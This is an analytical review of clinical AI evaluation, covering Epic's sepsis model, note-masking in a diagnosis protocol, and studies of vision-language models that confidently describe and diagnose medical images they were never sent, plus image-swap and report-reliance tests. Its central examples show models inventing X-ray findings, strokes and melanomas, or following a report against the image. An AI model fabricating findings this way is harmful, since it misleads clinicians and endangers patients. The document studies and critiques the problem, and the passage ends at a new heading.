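Epic responded to the 2024 study by pointing to hospitals that had used the same model in other workflows. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports Epic's statement that patients at these hospitals reportedly had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) describes a study in which patients also spent fewer days in hospital.

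These results are compatible with those from Michigan. An alert that goes off just after the order can still speed up treatment, for instance by prompting a pharmacist to prepare the drug. In the study of 21 emergency patients, the antibiotics typically reached the patient 38.5 minutes after the score crossed the threshold, so there was some time to save. But the model can provide this benefit without finding patients whom the doctors have missed.

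By then Epic had replaced the model. It began work on a second version in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and released it in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, and Epic can adjust it to each hospital's data. It also uses an international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs.

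Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They repeated the time-censored test, setting the cut-off at the time clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test, or a culture of blood or another body fluid.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before first order | Sepsis cases excluded |
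|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20.0% |

The AUROC fell by at most 0.03, so the second version does not seem to need doctors' orders to identify patients at risk. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first order. It also did better than the first version at all four sites. However, at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

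The last column of the table shows that the evidence omits patients who met the criteria within the first hour. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, these patients were almost a third of all sepsis cases.

The Sepsis-3 label also depends on what clinicians do. Researchers usually identify a suspected infection by looking in the records for a culture and antibiotics. If nobody ordered these for a patient with sepsis, the patient counts as healthy and a correct alert counts as a false alarm. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order both, which helps create the label that makes the alert correct. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect of this kind unlikely, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old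 one.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided this feedback in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (preprint) because the model ran silently at their three hospitals. They used the second version without local adjustment and found an AUROC of 0.86 across 31,951 hospitalisations when they took each patient's maximum score. They took that maximum from the last eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. A doctor looking at a score cannot know which of these periods applies.

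The researchers then tested, for every hour after admission, whether the highest score of the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every correct one. The AUROC may have dropped partly because this method compares patients at the same hour of their stay. Almost three quarters of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and high scores were most common early on, so timing alone can raise a model's AUROC when a test mixes all hours. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but the hospitals in that study had adjusted the model to their own data.

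As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, and that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

### Masking the diagnosis in clinical notes

Many newer models also read clinicians' notes, where a clinician may record a suspicion long before anyone places an order or enters a diagnosis code. Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, plan to train a model that finds patients with this syndrome earlier. It is an inherited disorder that causes overly flexible joints and chronic pain, and patients wait an average of 22.1 years for the diagnosis. They have published the protocol, which includes a test for whether the model relies on suspicions already in the notes, but no results yet.

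The protocol first divides each patient's history into periods of one to three years and discards any period that overlaps or follows the first diagnosis code. But a doctor may have written "possible Ehlers-Danlos" before that date. A model could learn to rely on the name, score well on diagnosed patients and fail on the undiagnosed patients it is meant for, whose notes never mention it.

After training, the researchers will mask every mention of the syndrome, hypermobility and closely related diagnostic terms in the test patients' notes, and run the model again. They will compare the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who should be evaluated, with and without the masking. They will keep sensitivity the same in both runs, since a stricter threshold alone could raise the positive predictive value. If the value falls substantially with masking, for example by more than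 10 percentage points, they will retrain the model on masked notes only and report that version as the main result.

Fixing the threshold in advance prevents the researchers from explaining away an unwelcome result, but a 10-point drop is large for a model of this kind. If 25% of the patients it flags using the full notes deserve an evaluation, and only 16% of those it flags using the masked notes do, the model has lost more than a third of its yield, yet the 9-point drop doesn't trigger the retraining.

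The masking can also remove too much. "Hypermobility" is both part of the disease's name and its main physical sign, so the model may do worse because it has lost real evidence. The masking may also miss clues such as a referral to a geneticist, which can reveal what a doctor suspected even if the note never names the disease.

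## Models that describe and diagnose images they were never sent

A model that reads clinical notes can pick up a doctor's suspicion from their wording. A vision-language model can take similar clues from the question that accompanies an image, and sometimes it receives only the question, for instance when an upload fails. A radiologist who received only the question would ask for the scan. In the Stanford University preprint *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested what leading models of late 2025 do when the image is missing.

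The researchers use the word "mirage" for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. They distinguish it from the more familiar hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a task it otherwise handles correctly, such as an invented citation in an essay. In a mirage, the model gets the task itself wrong because it treats the missing image as present and bases the rest of its answer on it.

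### Two hundred questions with no image attached

The test set, Phantom-0, contains 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, license plates and birds. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question through the models' programming interfaces (APIs), without an image or further instructions. If a question also made sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added a request to answer from the image.

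GPT-5 then checked whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a mirage rate of more than 60% across the categories.

A detailed description is not evidence that a model received an image. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a chest X-ray that did not exist, describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size. Gemini-3-Pro diagnosed an acute stroke and named the artery. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the features a pathologist would expect to see in that tissue.

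The true rate could be higher or lower than the reported one because of the judge's rule. The rule doesn't test whether a response describes an image, so it counts general textbook answers as mirages, along with refusals that give a reason other than the missing image, such as a policy against medical advice. But it doesn't count a response that invents a tumour and adds "probably". Some questions also presuppose a finding, such as a fracture, so to answer well a model has to reject both the finding and the assumption that there is an image.

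Instructions that developers commonly add to such tests made the problem worse. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction was meant to tie the answer to the image, but it seems to have led the models to respond as if they had received one.

Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat applications, which suggests that these include safeguards. However, adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" raised the rate to roughly that of the APIs. A hospital that builds a model into its own software would normally use the API, and its software may well add such a line automatically. If an image gets lost on the way, the hospital could receive a finished report instead of an error message. Software can easily check that a file has arrived, but a corrupt or blank file would pass that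 check. Asadi and colleagues suggest also comparing each answer with the one the model gives without the image, as MARCUS, their companion system for heart diagnosis, does.

### Urgent diagnoses

To find out which diseases a model invents, the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose "my" skin mole, ECG, brain MRI, chest X-ray or pathology image. They sent each request 200 times, each time falsely stating that one image was attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

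Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* describes this bias toward disease as a property of the models in general, but the experiment covered only one model and one wording of the prompt. Asking for a final diagnosis may have favoured disease, since people seldom ask for one when nothing is wrong. GPT-5, by contrast, invented a normal chest X-ray. An invented melanoma may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and an invented normal X-ray may lead a doctor to send home someone with a collapsed lung.

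### How much of the score remains without images

Asadi and colleagues then turned to benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare models. They gave four models the questions from six benchmarks with and without the images and calculated

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

Each model's average was between 70% and 80%. The benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, and those toward the top included the three medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions).

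These percentages include lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD test consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions, and a coin would get half of them right. A model that scores 80% with the images and flips a coin without them has a mirage score of 62.5%, even if it reads every image it receives. Subtracting the chance score c from both accuracies removes this effect:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

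On the MicroVQA benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, for a mirage score of 71%. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that random answers score 22.0%. Correcting for guessing lowers the mirage score to 55%, so GPT-5.1 kept more than half of its advantage over guessing when it had no images.

The mirage score also reflects the benchmark as much as the model. Gu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without images on cases from *JAMA*, as well as on the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases discussed earlier. On the *JAMA* cases, it scored 69.9% with images and 68.9% without them, a mirage score of 99%. On the *New England Journal* cases, its score fell from 66.9% with images to 37.3% without them, a mirage score of 56%.

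Asadi and colleagues report that for every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. This means a mirage score above 50%, which chance alone can produce on yes-or-no questions. Their counts contradict the claim in two cases. Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly without images, or 32.1%, and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 percentage points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images, and the images added 39.9 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

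The multiple-choice prompts required the models to select exactly one answer, so declining to answer would have violated the instructions. The scores therefore show how much the question text reveals about the answers, and Phantom-0 is the better test of whether a model detects that the image is missing. The prompts also named the benchmark, which raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy in a separate comparison. This suggests that the model had learned something about these benchmarks during training.

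### A text-only model that outscored radiology residents

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o wrote the questions from the radiologists' reports alone. It turned each report into bullet points, then turned these into questions with one right and three wrong options. The researchers withheld the X-rays so that GPT-4o could not misread them. Radiologists reviewed samples of the questions, and automatic checks were meant to exclude any that an internet search could answer. A question can pass such a check even if the wording of its options reveals the right answer.

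Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, with 3 billion parameters and no ability to process images, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public questions and answers, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the large vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The original language model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions before this training.

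The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it sounds. The human scores that Pal and colleagues published come from three trainee radiologists, who answered questions on 200 cases and scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. Unlike the text-only model, they had not trained on 100,000 questions by the same author. Pal and colleagues used the same human scores to claim that MedGemma, a vision-language model, had surpassed human experts with 83.8%. The text-only model's success undermines this claim, since a model can evidently score that well against the trainees without reading X-rays. It is unknown whether MedGemma used the same clues.

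MicroVQA illustrates how such clues can arise. Biologists wrote its questions and answers, and Burgess and colleagues first had a language model convert them to multiple choice in the usual way. GPT-4o scored 93% on this version without the images. Its written reasoning showed that it could often rule out wrong options using general knowledge of biology, or because they were vaguer than the right one.

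The researchers responded with an automatic procedure, RefineBot. One model answers a question and explains its strategy, and another rewrites the question and the wrong options so that the strategy no longer works. The cycle repeats until the first model fails, or until a third finds that the question has changed too much. GPT-4o scored 79.7% on a version that already followed the rules for medical exams, and 46.8% after RefineBot revised it. Even on the finished benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images, not far below the 50.3% that human biologists scored with them.

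Gu and colleagues found similar clues when they changed the answer options on their 175 questions that needed the image. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score without images from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions. Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" gave the models a chance to abstain, but their scores rose by about five to eight points, apparently because they treated "Unknown" as an easy option to rule out.

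### Telling the model to guess

Developers who want to know which questions need an image often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, its score was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

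The researchers infer that the model relies on obvious clues when told to guess without the image, and also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it treats the image as present. That is possible, but the added instruction also asked the model to write down its reason, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. A model told that the image is missing may also decline to answer more often, and refusals count as wrong answers, as they did for GPT-4o on the 175 questions. Whatever the cause, a developer who tells the model that the image is missing will underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

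### Removing the compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for repairing existing benchmarks. It has four steps.

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and without telling it that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, then remove whatever it can answer too.
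4. Test the models with images on the questions that remain.

The researchers skipped the third step and applied the rest to three models. This left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, roughly a quarter of each. The table shows accuracy before and after this filtering. The no-image column is calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly in the first step.

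| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images, all questions | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
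| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

On MicroVQA the accuracies fell sharply, with GPT-5.1 dropping from 61.5% to 15.4%. The questions have five options, so a model that saw no image should still score about 20% by guessing. Because 15.4% is below that, it can't be read as the share of microscope images GPT-5.1 can interpret, and the difference from 61.5% can't be read as the share it only appeared to interpret.

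### Why the remaining score is too low

B-Clean removes the questions a model answered from the wording, but it also removes those the model guessed correctly. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 five-option questions whose wording gives no clue to the answer, and a model can read 30% of the images and guesses on the rest. With images, it gets 300 questions right by reading and a fifth of the other 700 by guessing, for a total of 440, or 44%. Without images, it guesses on every question and gets 200 right.

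B-Clean now removes those 200 questions, although none of them was faulty. The model can read the images for 240 of the remaining 800. If it makes the same guess whenever it sees a given question, it gets the other 560 wrong, because B-Clean kept only the questions where that guess failed. Its score falls from 44% to 30% (240 out of 800). In general, the score of a model that repeats its guesses and can read a share v of the images falls from v + (1 − v)/5 to v. If the model in this example instead guesses afresh each time, it still scores 44%. Real models are probably somewhere in between, which is how a score can end up below chance. GPT-5.1 could have scored its 15.4% by reading about 15% of the remaining images, or none of them.

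Using three models removes more questions than using one, and each additional model would remove more. If each model independently has a 20% chance of guessing the answer to a question whose wording offers no clues, the probability that at least one is right, and the question is removed, is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. So B-Clean could discard almost half of a flawless benchmark. The counts for MicroVQA suggest that something like this happened. If the three models' correct answers without images had been independent of one another, about 219 questions would have remained, and 240 did. If the wording had revealed the answers to one fixed set of questions, the models would mostly have answered the same ones correctly, and more would have remained.

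B-Clean removed many questions for which the image made a difference. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without them, so it got at least 185 right only when it had the image. Only 37 of its correct answers are in the cleaned benchmark, so B-Clean removed at least 148 questions that GPT-5.1 got right only with the image. It removed them because one of the Gemini models had answered them without the image.

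The cleaned questions are also harder than average, since their wording often suggests a wrong answer. They resemble cases in which the patient's history suggests the wrong diagnosis. A scan matters most in those cases, so a low score on the cleaned questions is still a reason for concern.

Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning, not as absolute measures. They note that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place. The new gaps between them are 2.0 points on 514 questions and 1.1 points on 428, which could easily be due to chance. The more convincing change is on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1 lost its entire 8-point lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro.

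Each model scored zero on the remaining questions in the first image-free run by construction, so a second image-free run on them would show how much of its score with images could be luck.

### Correct without the image, but not necessarily blind to it

A model that answers correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one. Similarly, Burgess and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right answer from language patterns it has learned, even when the question calls for the image.

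Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images, and their results would contradict such a claim. Images raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA by 36.7 points. If the model made no use of the images, only the prompts or random variation could explain this gain, and neither seems likely to produce one so large. Part of the gain could still come from memory, if a familiar image helped the model recall a published answer.

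Gu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They chose 40 questions from the *New England Journal* and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. They interpret GPT-5's drop as a sign that it relies on brittle associations between images and answers. But if GPT-5 had not used the images, it would still have given the old answer 83.3% of the time and could have scored at most 16.7%, so it must have used the new image in many cases. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

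Marcus went further than the study in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, taking the findings as a sign that many jobs requiring visual understanding will be safe until researchers develop entirely new techniques. Mohammad Asadi, the study's first author, told Live Science that the models are "very good at interpreting images" but also very good at convincing people.

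A model can do better on average with images and still ignore them in some cases. In one example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), InternVL3-38B was asked which structure a large mass was growing from. It answered "pituitary gland" whether it was given the right image, an unrelated image or a blank one. The question came from a set on chest images, but the pituitary gland is at the base of the brain.

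### One failure or two

Asadi and colleagues did not examine what happens inside a model during a mirage. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, argue that the term "mirage" covers two failures. In textual bias, the model answers from the wording alone. In a spurious image, it forms an internal representation of something that is not there and answers from that. If they are right, rewriting questions to remove clues would help only with textual bias.

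They ran two open models on questions from VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, with and without the images. They labelled a response given with the image "mirage-like" if the model had given the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had responded without the image that it could not answer. They also used another model to paraphrase each question four times, to find pairs of responses, one of each kind, to the same image and nearly the same question.

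The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from the numbers inside the model as it processes an image and a question. The basic probes were right between 57% and 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that read only the text of the responses was right between 45% and 67% of the time, so the internal numbers seem to contain some information about the label that the wording does not. Probes that used the difference between the internal numbers with and without the image were right up to 97% of the time. But the labels also came from comparing the model with and without the image, so part of that accuracy may result from how the labels were made.

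The case for two failures rests mainly on VQA-RAD, where the probes generally worked best. According to another model's assessment, 98% of the mirage-like responses there were to questions that a person could not answer without the image, against 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. To measure how much the wording helps the model itself, Ben-Levi and colleagues defined a Prior Harnessing Index:

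PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q∅)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer a*, Q is the question without its image, and Q∅ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?" A positive value means the wording makes the correct answer more likely. For the smaller model, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Because the wording of the VQA-RAD questions did not help, the researchers infer that the model was relying on spurious images.

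A low PHI does not rule out textual bias, however, because the index covers only the correct answer. A model that says "yes" to every question about a fracture is following the wording, even when the correct answer is "no." Another result from Ben-Levi and colleagues also fits poorly with the theory. If MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA mixed two kinds of failure, separating the questions that need an image from those that do not should have made the probes more accurate, but it did not. The researchers call the division between the two failures a hypothesis and say that testing it would require changing the model's internal states directly.

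A more basic problem is that their labels can count a proper reading of the image as mirage-like. If the question already suggests the right answer, a model that reads the image properly may give that answer both with and without it. Testing with a wrong image could distinguish such a model from one that follows the question's wording, but *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes that the labels involve no such test. Its own experiments use blank images, wrong images from the same field and images from other fields.

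## Replacing the image to see whether the answer changes

Swap tests keep the question and replace the whole image. They check whether a model uses the image it is given, which running a benchmark without images does not show. If the answers stay the same even where the new images call for different ones, the answers did not depend on what the images showed.

### What each replacement removes

The table lists the replacements used in *Beyond Accuracy* and *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, two 2026 preprints by overlapping teams.

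| Replacement | What the model still has | What a drop in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The text | The image added something to the text |
| Uniform grey image | The text and a sign that an image is attached | The same, but without a missing file to notice |
| Random image from the same benchmark | The text and an ordinary medical image | The model used the content of the original image |
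| Original image cut into patches and reordered | Colours and fine texture | The model used the shape and position of structures |
| Similar image with a different answer | The same type of image, often the same body part | The model used details that distinguish the two images |
| Original image with noise, blur, compression or covered patches | Most of the image | The model needs detail that the damage removed |

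A grey image and a missing image can give very different results. One open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 56.5% with the real images, 43.5% with grey ones and 34.5% with none. A version trained further on medical images scored 58.8%, 46.3% and 54.8%. Compared with a grey image, the real image seems to help both versions about equally (13.0 and 12.5 points), but compared with no image, it adds 22 points for the original and only 4 for the medical version.

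A random replacement image resembles those the model usually receives, but it may show the wrong organ. In one example from *Beyond Accuracy*, a chest X-ray replaced an abdominal CT, and the question was whether the liver was normal. The version trained on images replied that it could not tell from a chest X-ray. A version trained on text noted that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, but still described the liver as normal in size and called it normal.

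### Three measures and how they can disagree

Zafar and colleagues define three measures in *Beyond Accuracy*:

blank drop = accuracy with the real image − accuracy with a blank image

visual reliance score = accuracy with the real image − accuracy with another image

image sensitivity = share of questions whose answer changes when another image replaces the real one

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions once with the real image and once with a different one, both before and after further training. An answer is "right" if it matches the answer recorded for the real image.

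| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right with both images | 25 | 38 |
| Right only with the real image | 25 | 22 |
| Right only with the other image | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong with both, different answers | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong with both, same answer | 25 | 32 |

Accuracy with the real images rises from 50% to 60%. The visual reliance score rises from 15 points (50 − 35) to 20 (60 − 40). But image sensitivity falls from 50% (25 + 10 + 15) to 30% (22 + 2 + 6).

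The visual reliance score subtracts the answers that were right only with the other image from those that were right only with the real one. It leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, whereas image sensitivity counts every change. In this example, 17 of the 20 changes that disappeared had no benefit, so the lower sensitivity is hardly a loss. A model that answered at random would have a high image sensitivity and a visual reliance score near zero.

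Even a perfect reader would not reach an image sensitivity of 100%. If the correct answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are evenly split, about half of the randomly chosen replacement images will have the same correct answer as the original.

### Training with and without images

Zafar and colleagues used these measures to compare the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the text-trained and image-trained versions. Another team had trained both versions by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training makes the attempts that end in the right answer more likely. The text-trained version practised on about 23,000 questions, and the image-trained version on questions from PMC-VQA, which is also one of the four benchmarks in the test. Zafar's team took 100 questions from each benchmark.

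| Version | Accuracy | Blank drop | Visual reliance score | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 13.0 points | 12.7 points | 48.2% |
| Text-trained | 56.2% | 11.5 points | 10.5 points | 50.0% |
| Image-trained | 58.8% | 12.5 points | 10.0 points | 39.8% |

They conclude that this kind of training improves accuracy while weakening the model's use of images. The averages only partly support this. The image-trained version's gain of 2.3 points could be due to chance, as the team's later preprint acknowledges, and the drop in accuracy with blank images barely changed. Image sensitivity did fall, but the claim that the model ignored the image in 60.2% of its answers is overstated, since the correct answer would have been the same for some of the replacement images.

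The results on PMC-VQA are more convincing. With the right images, the image-trained version scored 57% and the original 50%. With blank images, they scored 48% and 29%, and with other images, 44% and 25%. Training taught the model to answer many of these questions without the right image, which could account for its entire gain with the right image.

On PathVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, the text-trained version scored 65% with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones. The researchers read this as a sign that the right images disrupted patterns the model had learned from text. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points in favour of the wrong images to 5 in favour of the right ones, so the result may be due to chance.

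### Rewarding a model for changing its answer

If training rewards only correct answers, a model can earn the reward by learning the questions. Zafar and colleagues therefore added a second reward when they trained CORAL, another version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each training question, they found the most similar image whose recorded answer was different. The total reward is

r = 1[a(x, t) is correct] + 0.5 · 1[a(x, t) ≠ a(x⁻, t)]

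where a is the model's answer, x is the real image, x⁻ is the similar one and t is the question. Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and as 0 otherwise. A model that gives the right answer regardless of the image earns 1, while one that gives the right answer and changes it for the similar image earns 1.5.

| Measure | Original | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
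| Accuracy, grey image | 43.5% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy, no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Accuracy, shuffled image | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 30.2% |

Accuracy with the real images rose by almost 7 percentage points (confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). The share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with a shuffled one fell from 14% to 6%. Both changes are larger than chance would explain. The researchers call this share the visual hallucination rate, although it doesn't measure whether the model described things that weren't in the image.

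However, CORAL changed its answers less often than the original model, the opposite of what the second reward was meant to achieve. The researchers report this as an unfavourable result. (They define image sensitivity as the share of answers that stay the same, so a higher value means fewer changed answers.) The lower rate of change may explain part of the drop from 14% to 6%, since a model that changes fewer answers has fewer chances to go from wrong to right. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points with a grey image and by 16.3 with no image, so much of CORAL's gain may come from having learned the questions better. Three of the four test benchmarks also supplied its training images.

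The choice of similar images may be part of the problem. Some pairs had a similarity of 1.00, the maximum, so they may have been the same picture used in two different questions. Changing the answer for an identical picture earns the extra reward, but the change can't come from reading the picture.

The meaning of "shuffled" in these results is also unclear. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a shuffled image as another image from the benchmark, while the CORAL preprint describes it as the original image with its patches reordered. Yet both preprints report the same scores, to within rounding, for the three versions they share, so at least one of the descriptions probably doesn't match what the researchers ran.

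In a separate comparison without CORAL, the researchers replaced images with similar ones on ten benchmarks, using 500 questions from each. The models lost at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and 48 to 61 points on general ones, which include questions about charts and everyday photographs. The preprint gives only these ranges. The models seem to depend far less on medical images than on general ones, but models that score little above their blank-image accuracy have few points to lose. Two similar chest X-rays may well have the same correct answer, whereas two similar charts usually contain different numbers.

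### When the model also reads the report

In practice, a model may receive a radiologist's report along with the image, and the report often contains the answer. *Modalens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the report reduces the image's influence. The researchers showed MedGemma-27B 3,199 chest X-rays from 293 patients and asked 14 yes-or-no questions about each. Then they replaced each X-ray with one from another examination, nearly always of the same patient, and asked again. They ran all 44,786 comparisons with and without the original report.

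The model changed its answer in 4.26% of the pairs with the report and in 20.94% without it. The replacement images were the same in both runs, so the difference of 16.7 points is due to the report. Three other models, from two different families, showed differences of 13 to 20 points.

The researchers edited the report in a smaller test, with one question per X-ray, to find out which part of it mattered. The model changed 10.3% of its answers without a report and 1.4% with the full one. With neutral text of the same length, it changed 8.2%, so the presence of text alone explains little of the effect. When the researchers deleted the sentences about the finding in question, it changed 11.6%. When they replaced those sentences with the opposite statement, the model's answers matched the original label only 4.3% of the time, so it usually followed the report even when the report contradicted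 the image.

A warning that the report might be wrong made almost no difference. In the same smaller test, the model changed 1.50% of its answers with the warning and 1.22% without it.

Relying on the report can be reasonable, because the report is an expert's reading of the image. If a doctor asks the model to summarise a report, the model should follow it. But if a hospital uses the model as a second reader to catch what the radiologist missed, an answer taken from the report is useless. The study can't show how often the model was wrong to follow the report, because its labels for the X-rays also came from reports.

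The image can influence the model even when the answer stays the same. The researchers also recorded log p(yes) − log p(no), the model's preference for "yes" over "no". With the report present, this preference moved by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of the pairs, although only 4.7% of the answers changed under that version of the prompt. Some answers never changed because the model gave the same one to everybody. Without the report and under the same prompt, it answered "yes" to nearly every question about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung).

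### Another patient's ECG

In the emergency department, the text can be informative even when it doesn't contain the answer. The preprint *ECG Mirage* (Liang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gave four vision-language models each patient's record from the first 90 minutes and an image of the patient's ECG. The models had to predict whether the patient would need intensive care and whether the patient would deteriorate within 24 hours. In the controls, the models received either no ECG or one from another patient with a different outcome.

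The researchers distinguish two failures. In ECG neglect, predictions are no better with the patient's own ECG than with another patient's or with none. In ECG confusion, the patient's own ECG gives better predictions than no ECG, but no better ones than another patient's. Comparing predictions with and without the ECG would miss ECG confusion, because adding any ECG seems to help.

None of the four models predicted intensive care better with the patient's own ECG than with another patient's. This is weak evidence that they ignored the ECG, at least for Qwen3.5-4B, because that model was barely better than chance with any input. The results after training were more informative. The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's balanced accuracy for intensive care.

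| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Own ECG | Another patient's ECG | No ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.3% | 52.5% | 53.4% |
| LoRA | 74.7% | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| Visual prompts | 70.6% | 54.1% | 55.5% |

LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, gave the most accurate model, but it did just as well without an ECG. The researchers' own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns four visual prompts, lists of numbers that can affect the answer only through the image. The researchers first trained these prompts to predict the outcome, then to make the correct outcome more probable with the patient's own ECG than with another patient's.

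With visual prompts, the model scored 16.5 points higher on the patient's own ECG than on another patient's. However, it did worse with the ECG than the LoRA model did without it, so its dependence on the ECG gives a hospital no reason to prefer it. Liang and colleagues also warn that a gap can widen because the control scores are poor. That applies to the no-ECG score here, because the visual prompts work only through the image, and without an image the model is almost the same as the untrained one.

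The swapped ECGs are the better control. They all came from patients with the opposite outcome, so if the model had relied on the ECG alone, its balanced accuracy should have fallen to about 29% (100 − 70.6), but it fell only to 54.1%. The model may combine the ECG with the record, or it may have learned to recognise when the two come from different patients.

### Blank scans in cancer imaging

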